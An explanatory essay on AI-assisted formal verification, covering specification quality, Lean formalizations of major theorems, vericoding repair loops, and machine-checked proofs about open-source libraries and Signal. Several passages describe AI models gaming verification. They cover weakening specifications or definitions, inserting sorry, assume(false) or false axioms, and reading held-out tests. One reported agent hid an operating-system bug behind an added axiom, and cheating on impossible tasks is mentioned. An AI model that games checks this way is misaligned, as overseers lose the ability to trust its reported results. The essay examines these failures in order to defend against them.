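Both specifications accept all three correct programs, so their soundness is 3/3. The weak one rejects five of the ten broken programs, so its completeness is 5/10, while the adequate one rejects all ten. Adding a requirement to the adequate one that the output be in increasing order would leave its completeness at 10/10 but lower its soundness to 1/3. Neither score is useful alone, because a specification can get perfect completeness by rejecting every program or perfect soundness by accepting every program.

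The scores depend on which inputs and broken programs are used. The last program in the table happens to return the right output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so with that list alone the adequate specification would score 9/10. If all ten broken programs had returned numbers missing from the input, the weak specification would have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the errors to resemble mistakes that people and models make. The scores also depend on what the user wants. For a user who wants the numbers in order of first appearance, two of the three "correct" programs are broken, and the "adequate" specification accepts both, so its completeness drops to 10/12.

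Lahiri's own version of the method needs only tests that pair an input with a correct output, so a team can use it before anyone has written any code. A specification is sound if it holds for every pair. The method then alters the outputs and measures how many altered outputs the specification rejects. Specifications with phrases like "for all x" often can't be run directly on an example, so Lahiri used symbolic techniques to evaluate them. These techniques revealed the fault in the common-items specification. Across the whole evaluation, they also found three specifications that reviewers had mislabeled and two that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent.

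For a small function, one can also count the outputs a specification permits. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the weak specification allows 65 different outputs, every ordering of every subset of the numbers 1 to 4. The adequate one allows 24, the possible orders of all four numbers. A user who is told that only the order is unspecified can decide whether it matters without reading any logic.

### Comparing prose, specification and code

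Another check looks for disagreement among different descriptions of the same program. Clover (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares a function's code, its formal annotations, and its docstring, the English comment explaining what the function does. A verifier checks the code against the annotations. For the other comparisons, a language model rebuilds one description from another, for example by writing new code from the docstring alone, and Clover checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. On 60 textbook programs in Dafny, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones.

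In that experiment, the incorrect examples contained inconsistencies that Clover could find. There may be none when one model writes the description, specification and code from the same request. If the model interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number, but the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely, all three will contain the same mistake and every comparison will succeed.

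If a model misreads 10% of requests, three independent readings would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time, but three documents based on one reading would all be wrong 10% of the time. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. When Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file on a remote machine, all six chose the wrong source. The documents therefore need to be compared with something from the user, such as the original request or a few approved examples.

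Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean shows how badly checks by other models can fail. In spring 2026, the company announced a library of 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) recounts that Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. One Lean user, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another, Brian Nugent, found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry book appeared to be exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. These comments cover individual books rather than all 26, but chance is unlikely to explain McCarthy's finding.

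### How well models write specifications

Two benchmarks from 2025 measured specification writing separately from coding and proving. VERINA, by Ye, Yan and colleagues, has 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of them, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a valid proof for 3.6%. CLEVER, by Thakur, Lee and colleagues, has 161 problems and a stricter test. A model's specification counts only if there is a proof that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. The model must then write code and prove that the code meets the reference specification. The best systems completed both stages for only one problem.

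Proof was by far the weakest skill in those results, but that is no longer true, as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Specification writing seems to have improved less, although the evidence comes from different tasks. In Zhang and Zhai's 2026 benchmark of real projects, most of GPT-5's postconditions were still incomplete. A likely reason is that a model can try a proof thousands of times and learn from the checker each time it fails, while no checker gives the same feedback on whether a specification matches what somebody wanted.

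According to Xena, 290 of the results in the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Xena's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished, so the 13% is not a rate of translation errors. But knowing that a paper comes with checked Lean code isn't enough to know what the code proves.

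### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The proof fills 175,187 Lean files and about 17 million lines, far more than anyone will read, but the statement it proves takes only one line.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s), whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib's version, in ordinary notation, is:

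```
for every complex number s:
    if  ζ(s) = 0
    and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n
    and s ≠ 1
    then the real part of s is 1/2
```

*The Twenty Lines*, a web page by Artificial Wasteland about the statements in the proof, tests this statement by removing its conditions, much as one would test a specification by checking that it rejects broken programs. Without the second condition, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2.

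In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), David Loeffler and Michael Stoll recall that Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis omitted the condition s ≠ 1, and that two other mathematicians noticed. Mathematically, ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and as a side effect Mathlib's ζ(1) is about −0.977. If that arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the statement without the condition would have been trivially false. Since the value isn't 0, the statements with and without the condition are equivalent, and Loeffler's first version was correct by luck.

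Someone also had to check that the 17 million lines prove this statement and not a similar-looking one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with Alpöge's theorem and found them identical. The match would mean little if the release had changed the definition of ζ. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by checking that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

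Alpöge's release also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. Its statements about these functions don't come from Mathlib, so fewer people had reviewed them beforehand. One covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Without "strictly", it would be false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0. There are about twenty lines to read in total. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an explanation of why the five theorems state what was intended.

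Those twenty lines are short because Mathlib contains careful definitions of the functions they mention. It lacks the definitions needed for some other famous statements. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

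For the classification, Xena considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if the definition of a simple group were too narrow, the theorem would cover fewer groups and become easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal the error.

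### The Navier-Stokes result

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A million-dollar prize problem is to determine whether their solutions can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops infinite speed at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can, together with a version in Lean. Two disputes followed, one over whether the problem as written was the one people cared about, and the other over whether the Lean code matches the paper.

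OpenAI's proof applies a specially designed external force to the fluid. The official problem statement, written in 2000, permits such a force, but most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the prize problem settled but the main problem still open. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach with a force, replies that all known fluids are subject to some external force. Experts had 26 years to correct this requirement gap in the official statement, and no check of the Lean code against that statement could have revealed it.

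The second dispute is about translation. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In one, the theorem already has a faithful Lean statement, and the machine must find any valid Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide. In the other, the machine must translate a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments, without changing its meaning.

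Lean can accept a model's formalization of a proof even when the written proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a correct theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

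They found two similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker. For a bound on the pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality from the paper's, by a different method. OpenAI describes the repository's contents as formalizations of the results in the papers, which is inaccurate for these intermediate results.

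Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean proof uses a weaker estimate than the paper's, so the theorem evidently doesn't need the stronger one. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate in other work, because Lean has not checked it. Software has the same problem when one team proves the main function correct and another relies on the documentation of an internal function.

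OpenAI does not seem to have replied directly. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists forced Navier-Stokes blow-up among the theorems that people have formalized, which is compatible with the criticism because both accept the theorem. Xena recommends asking four questions about a Lean proof, including whether its statement matches the informal one, but not whether the proof follows the written argument. By that standard, a theorem needs no written proof. The Riemann hypothesis came close to this situation. Its Lean proof was complete, but Rubinstein's 265-page guide, drafted within two days of the release, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

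### Why perfect translation is impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook with a list of polynomials, numbered by e. For a particular e, the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

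The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. If every value of n gives an equation with a solution, then r is undefined, and a faithful translator should decline to translate the passage as it stands. To check this, the translator would have to determine whether the equation for a given n has a solution, and no program can do that for all equations, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Even a hypothetical device that could do it might check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on forever without finding a suitable n. The question is therefore harder than the halting problem, the standard example of something no program can decide. More complicated definitions make it harder still, without limit.

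Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't ensure that the accepted translation matches the textbook. For example, Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The textbook uses the smallest n for which a polynomial has no solution, but x₁ + x₂ − n has a solution for every n (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so no such n exists. The Lean code still sets n to 0 and r to 1, and the theorem compiles.

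The result rules out a system that handles every possible text and is never wrong. It doesn't show that faithful translation is rare or that ordinary texts are hard, and it limits human translators just as much if they can do no more than a computer. As Bastounis and colleagues recognize, it doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know". The translator can also state the assumption openly by writing "if such an n exists, then …". That changes what the textbook says, but the reader can see exactly which question is open. The theorem also has little bearing on requests like "remove duplicates", where it is unclear what the user wants and one question can resolve the ambiguity.

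The default value is a more practical warning, since the same error can easily occur in software. Suppose a clinic numbers its appointments from 0 and specifies that its booking program must offer the lowest-numbered free one. When every appointment is taken, the set of free appointments is empty, and a specification written with Lean's function requires the program to offer appointment 0. A program that books two patients into that appointment can then be proved correct. The person writing the specification can prevent this by requiring a proof that a free appointment exists before the program offers one, and by deciding what should happen when there is none.

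## Having a model write the code and the proof

Once people have settled on a specification, a language model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets it. Bursuc and colleagues call this "vericoding", as opposed to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an English description and nobody proves anything about the result. If a proof attempt fails, the program verifier or proof assistant reports where, and the model can use that report to try again.

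### The generate-check-repair loop

In Bursuc and colleagues' experiments, the loop worked like this:

1. The researchers fix the specification. Each task file contains it, along with any definitions it uses, and has gaps where the code and the proof belong.
2. The model reads the file and writes something for each gap. It may add helper functions and lemmas, which are small theorems that support the main one.
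3. A script searches the model's text for known ways of skipping the proof.
4. The script inserts that text into the original file, and Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the whole file.
5. If steps 3 and 4 both succeed, the model has solved the task. If not, it gets the failed file and the error messages, and returns to step 2.
6. After five attempts, or ten for a difficult set of tasks about very large numbers, the task counts as a failure.

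The model can revise the code as well as the proof. It must do this when the code is wrong, but it may also change correct code that is hard to reason about. A simpler algorithm is often easier to prove correct but slower to run, and a specification with no speed requirement allows it.

The difficulty for the model depends on the tool. *AlgoVeri* describes a "syntax barrier" for Dafny and Verus, where the model has to write annotations in a language that is rare in its training data, and a "search barrier" for Lean, where it has to find the steps of the proof.

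### A function and its loop invariant

The Dafny function below uses linear search to look for a number x in an array. *AlgoVeri* also uses linear search as its example. The symbol `==>` means "implies", and `forall i ::` means "for every i".

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (k: int)
  ensures 0 <= k <= a.Length
  ensures k < a.Length ==> a[k] == x
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] != x
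{
  k := 0;
  while k < a.Length && a[k] != x
    invariant 0 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] != x
    decreases a.Length - k
  {
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are the postconditions. Together they allow only one answer, which is the position of the first x, or the length of the array if x isn't there. The `invariant` and `decreases` lines belong to the proof and have no effect when the program runs.

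As in Hoare's division example, the loop invariants must hold before the first iteration, and every iteration must preserve them. Dafny checks both conditions automatically.

The second invariant is that x doesn't occur before position k. At the start k is 0, so there are no earlier positions. A pass begins only if a[k] isn't x, so the invariant is still true after k goes up by 1. The loop stops when k reaches the end of the array or a[k] is x, which implies the second postcondition. The invariants imply the other two. The `decreases` line proves that the loop stops, since the distance to the end of the array shrinks with every pass and can't fall below 0.

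Suppose a model's first attempt has no invariants and mistakenly starts k at 1. Dafny reports only that it can't prove the third postcondition. The model adds the two invariants. Dafny now reports that they don't hold before the first pass, which points to the line just above the loop. Starting k at 1 skips the first item, so the model changes it to 0, and the proof succeeds.

Writing these annotations requires knowledge of logic that most developers have never needed. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes this as a barrier to wider use and presents dafny-annotator, a tool that uses a language model to add the annotations.

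### What the model must not be able to change

The loop rewards any edit that makes the checker accept the file, and making the theorem easier works as well as improving the program.

One of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s with the ones digit first. A helper definition, `str2int`, converts a list to the number it represents. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the two inputs. Given [1, 1] and [1], which represent 3 and 1, the function should return [0, 0, 1], which represents 4.

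If the model could redefine `str2int` to give 0 for every list, a function that always returned the empty list would meet the specification, because 0 = 0 + 0. The text of the theorem would not change. Protecting the specification therefore means protecting everything it refers to, as well as several other files.

| File | What a model could do by editing it |
|---|---|
| Specification | Replace a postcondition with `true`, which every program satisfies |
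| Definitions that the specification uses | Change what the specification means without touching its text |
| Axioms and trusted libraries | Add a false axiom, from which any theorem follows |
| Environment model | Describe a machine on which the program's bug can't occur |
| The checker, its settings and the script that runs it | Turn off checking, or report success regardless |
| Tests kept for a final check | Read the expected answers and return them only for those inputs |

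Bursuc and colleagues held back their unit tests until the proof had passed, for the reason in the last row. They also checked for the first kind of edit when models translated specifications between languages. A second model compared each translation with the original, partly to catch complex postconditions that had been replaced with `true`.

Locking these files isn't enough, because the files that the model has to write can also contain ways around the proof. In Lean, `sorry` can stand in for any missing proof. In Verus, `assume(false)` tells the verifier to accept a false statement as true, which lets it prove anything the specification requires. Dafny has attributes that mark a statement as an axiom, switch off verification for part of a program, or declare that the code is somewhere else. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a study of failures that can go unnoticed when the verifier passes,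 refers to all three. The script in step 3 of the loop looks for such tricks, but it can find only the ones that somebody has thought to list.

Sometimes the model correctly concludes that the specification is wrong. It then needs a way to report the problem and stop, and a person should correct the specification. In the impossible-task experiments with GPT-5, giving the model the option to stop and report greatly reduced cheating.

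### Success rates

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported that off-the-shelf models solved 82% of their vericoding tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The task sets differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but their order makes sense given how much of the proof each tool finds by itself.

Adding an English description of the task made no significant difference to the score, which depended only on the formal specification. A model that used the description to identify and satisfy a requirement missing from the specification would not have scored higher.

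DafnyBench is an older and easier benchmark of 782 programs. It provides the code and specification, and the model has to add the annotations Dafny needs to verify the program. Bursuc and colleagues reported that the success rate on this kind of task had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

By June 2026, Breen, Letson and colleagues had reported in *AxDafny* (2026) that their repair loop solved 725 of the 782 (92.7%). They put this 6.5 percentage points above the strongest earlier result of its kind, which would make that result about 86%. The 96% therefore probably comes from a different way of counting. Either figure leaves little room for further progress on the benchmark. Breen and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from 250 competition programming problems, on which the repair loop did substantially better than GPT-5.5 alone. They found that passing the verifier and passing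 ordinary tests measure different aspects of the code, as one would expect if some programs are correct but too slow and others are correct but too hard for the model to prove.

The 27% for Lean is out of date because it comes from models that predate Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A benchmark of mostly single functions also no longer tests what the best systems can do. In newer benchmarks such as *Vero* (2026), agents must build whole verified repositories.

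### Proofs about code that people already use

Users of existing software would rather keep it than replace it with a verified rewrite. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that added proofs to two Rust libraries without changing any code that runs. One of them, curve25519-dalek, is part of the messaging app Signal. CryptoProver built a new proof for it in hours, while the library's developers had needed three people and five months to verify it by hand.

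The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because the hours are counted only after somebody has supplied the specifications and a library of trusted facts. The second library, chacha20, had no earlier proof. CryptoProver verified the portable version of its code against the public standard for the cipher, but not the faster versions that use a processor's instructions for handling several values at once.

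Python is a harder case because it has no precise written definition. In practice, Python is whatever the program CPython does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's C functions into Lean line by line and prove theorems about the translations.

One of these functions counts the numbers in a range. For a positive step, it returns 1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step, rounding the division down, so counting from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3 gives 1 + 9/3 = 4 numbers (0, 3, 6 and 9). The C code does this in unsigned 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. The Lean copy has to wrap around in the same way. If it used ordinary whole numbers, the theorem wouldn't cover the overflow that can happen in CPython.

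A proof about a copy is useful only if the copy behaves like the original, so the agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026 the project had accepted 4,071 functions, and about 16% of CPython was complete. It had also produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model like this is useful even before the proofs are finished, since people can test other versions of the program against it.

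### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The largest project of this kind avoids copying by proving theorems about compiled programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove that parts of 123 open-source libraries can't crash under stated conditions.

They began with fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on vast numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. A library doesn't run by itself, so somebody has to write an entry point, a small program that passes the generated bytes to the library. A typical one might look like this:

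```
int entry(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Document *doc = parse(data, size);
    if (doc != NULL) free_document(doc);
    return 0;
}
```

The test function has the library parse the bytes as a document, then releases the memory without inspecting the document's contents. The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes, and a run fails if the program crashes, uses memory it shouldn't, or violates an assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code).

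The fuzz test already has nearly everything a theorem needs. It has a program, a kind of input, and a rule for what counts as failure. Only the selection of inputs has to change, from the ones that the fuzzer happens to generate to all of them:

```
for every sequence of bytes shorter than 64 MB:
    the compiled program, run on that input in the modeled environment,
    exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion
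```

Nobody has to work out what each of the 123 unfamiliar libraries is for and write a specification for it, which would otherwise have been most of the work. The approach also extends the test to far more inputs, since the number of possible inputs shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, about two per library, and took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

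The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors with a published instruction set. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the proof is about the code it produced, including any mistakes it introduced. Developers also don't have to rewrite their libraries in a language designed for verification, as OpenNET stresses. But the theorem doesn't directly apply to the same library compiled for a laptop with a different processor, because the machine code is different.

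### Why the proofs are so long

OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The older, handwritten proof of the seL4 kernel had 23 lines per line of C, and fewer per instruction, because one line of C usually becomes several instructions.

Part of the reason is how much a high-level language takes care of. In C, adding an array item to a running total is one short line, `sum += a[i]`. In RISC-V it might become:

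```
slli t0, a1, 2      # t0 = 4 × i
add  t0, a0, t0     # t0 = address of item i
lw   t1, 0(t0)      # read the item from memory
addw a2, a2, t1     # add it to the total
```

The `lw` instruction reads from whatever address is in `t0`. To show that this is safe, the proof has to establish that `a0` still holds the array's starting address, that i is smaller than the array's length, that the array takes up four bytes per item, and that multiplying i by 4 didn't overflow. It also has to track everything the instruction leaves unchanged, because later steps depend on it. Dafny's language and solver handle most of this without the programmer seeing it. For machine code, somebody has to write it down, and loops still need invariants like the ones in `Find`, now stated in terms of registers and addresses.

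The programs are also bigger than their source code suggests, because they are static binaries, which contain their own copies of the system functions they call, such as those that reserve and release memory. A small entry point can bring in thousands of instructions that neither its author nor the library's developers wrote, and the proof has to cover the ones that can run.

As with the Riemann hypothesis, people can skip the proof, but they have to read the theorem and the description of the machine, which are far shorter.

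### The bugs it exposed

According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML documents. Certain inputs made libexpat use memory beyond the end of the space reserved for its data. Claude also found logic errors.

A proof can find a bug that years of fuzzing miss, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program reserves 256 bytes, numbered 0 to 255. It reads a two-byte length n from a file, checks that n ≤ 256, and later writes a marker at position n, but only if a four-byte checksum in the file is correct. The write is out of bounds only when n is 256. Purely random bytes would produce both that length and a correct checksum about once in 2.8 × 10¹⁴ attempts, or about once every nine years at a million attempts per second. Real fuzzers do better because they keep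 inputs that reach new parts of the program, but checksums are difficult for them too.

An attempted proof exposes the problem immediately. The write is safe only if n < 256, and the program establishes only that n ≤ 256. The model can't prove the stronger bound however it arranges the proof, but it can see from the case n = 256 what to fix.

EconoTimes reports that Claude patched bugs it found during the work. In those libraries, the theorem applies to the patched code, and the guarantee doesn't cover earlier versions. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes. It is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove, so the 239 entry points are the successes from a larger set.

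The patches need closer review than the proofs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change the program's behavior. Few patches passed. Some fixed only part of the vulnerability, and some subtly changed what the program did.

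They had chosen complicated vulnerabilities, so the failure rate for simpler bugs is probably lower. A no-crash proof also addresses half of their complaint, because the proof would fail if a patch left a way to crash the program from that entry point. The other half remains, because the easiest way to stop a parser from crashing on unusual documents is to reject them, including valid ones, and the proof would still succeed.

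### What "does not crash" leaves unsaid

The theorem guarantees that the program exits normally, but not that the library does what anybody wanted. If `parse` did nothing, or returned an empty document for every input, the entry point above would still exit normally. A theorem of this kind could also hold for an image library that returned a black rectangle for every photograph, or for a library that checked digital signatures and accepted forged ones.

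Fuzzing is also likely to miss errors like the double refund because, as Anthropic notes in its later work on logic bugs, they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A theorem made from a fuzz test uses that test's definition of failure, so it cannot be stricter than the test.

The strength of each of these 239 theorems depends on how much the fuzz test's author chose to assert. If a test asserts that decoding an encoded file returns the original, for example, a violation counts as a failure, and the theorem rules it out for every input under 64 MB.

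The theorem also does not cover library functions that the entry point never calls. It assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux. OpenNET adds that hardware faults and problems from linking libraries at run time are outside the proof.

Within those limits, the result is still valuable. Memory errors are among the flaws attackers exploit most, and a program that reads files from strangers is much safer if no file can cause one. Every program should be free of memory errors, so it makes sense to prove this for 123 libraries at once.

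In the same project, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel meets RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib format. The standard specifies a short header, the compressed data and a checksum of the original data. This theorem goes further than the one about Kim Morrison's Lean version of zlib, which covers only whether decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

Three silly programs show how much each kind of theorem rules out:

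| Program | Does not crash | Returns the original after a round trip | Follows the zlib standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an empty result for every input | Yes | No | No |
| "Compresses" and "decompresses" by copying the data unchanged | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads any valid zlib file, but writes files that hold the data uncompressed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the standard rules out the copying program, which would be useless to anyone who received a zlib file. The last program meets the standard because the format permits uncompressed blocks. Anyone who wants smaller files still has to ask for them or measure the output's size.

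A published standard is about as good a specification as a project can hope for. RFC 1950 dates from 1996, many independent programs follow it, and nobody wrote it to suit this code. Whoever translated it from English into logic could have made a mistake, but other people can check the translation against a document they already know.

Where no such standard exists, the researchers had to build and test their own. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, and a proof in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal account of CPython's behavior. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both this interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the differences, in roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases. These programs can't reveal an error in the proof, which is about the formal account, but they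 show where that account differs from CPython.

### Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a project to prove something closer to what users care about. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, describe how agents called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. They say the proof is more than three million lines of Lean. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the accompanying paper, puts it at about 6.5 million. The work took four weeks.

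Signal's developers had designed its protocol carefully, but a good design doesn't help if the code doesn't follow it. A program could skip a check or reuse a key and still exchange messages normally, so users wouldn't notice the mistake and fuzzing wouldn't cause a crash.

The theorems cover several properties, including confidentiality (an attacker can't read the messages) and authenticity (an attacker can't forge them). Forward secrecy means somebody who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means the two phones can switch to new keys the thief doesn't have. Signal gets these properties from a handshake called PQXDH, which sets up a shared secret, and from the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during the conversation.

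DeepMind's researchers used two kinds of proof, which support different conclusions. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key, and examines whether an attacker who sees and alters every message can ever get the key. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with realistic resources. It shows that such an attacker has only a negligible chance of success, provided that the underlying ciphers and other building blocks are as hard to break as people assume. The computational model is closer to reality, but proofs in it are usually harder.

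The computational proofs cover all four properties, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. The proof against a future attacker with a quantum computer shows only that the handshake stays secret, and it is symbolic, so it relies on a more idealized model of encryption.

DeepMind verified a small command-line program, not the Signal app itself. The program is compiled for the AArch64 processors found in most phones, and it uses Signal's library, libsignal, to set up a session between two people and exchange messages. The proof doesn't cover key generation or other parts of libsignal. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them, and every theorem about what happens afterward would still be true. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* recalls a failure of this kind, in which a faulty change to OpenSSL in the Debian operating system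 made its keys guessable.

Lean's kernel checked the agents' proofs, but people have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. Those lines are a tiny share of the total, but far more than the twenty or so in the statements about the Riemann hypothesis, because secrecy against an active attacker takes longer to define than the location of a function's zeros. A mistake in the definition of secrecy could make the theorem weaker than it looks.

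The researchers tested for that with two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed. They put each one back into a test program, and the agents proved that the program then violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failed proof, since a model can fail to prove a true theorem. But two bugs are a small sample, and both tested the symbolic theorems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the computational theorems would catch a similar mistake.

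The agents also flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine more closely. This short list may be useful to a team with limited time, even if nobody reads the proof.

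## Auditing what a finished proof leaves unproved

A machine can check a proof of several million lines, so an auditor only has to examine the trusted base. This is everything that the proof doesn't establish but that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. The Signal proof in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) has about 250 lines for every trusted line. The trusted lines are only the part of the trusted base written in Lean. The rest includes the proof checker and the actual processor, which has to behave as its description states.

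### The statement and its axioms

Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one seems to prove that 1 is prime.

| Trick | How an auditor can catch it |
|---|---|
| Add an axiom that 2 + 2 = 5 | List the axioms |
| Put `sorry` in place of the proof | Read the build warning or list the axioms |
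| Use a number system whose only number is 0 | Read the statement |
| Redefine the plus sign to add 1 more | Read the definitions |
| Define "prime" without requiring at least 2 | Read the definitions |
| Turn off the kernel with a debugging option | Recheck the stored proof with a separate checker |

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and any use of `sorry` appears there too. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and Anthropic reports that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses just those. Any other name on the list needs an explanation, because agents do add axioms. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe asking an agent to verify an operating system function that had a bug. The agent didn't spot the bug. It changed the code and added an axiom that concealed the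 problem.

The axiom list does not reveal a bad definition. The auditor has to find and read every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. Rocq has a command that collects them. If a trusted library already contains the same statement, a comparison tool can do much of this work, as one did when Anthropic checked its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem against Mathlib's.

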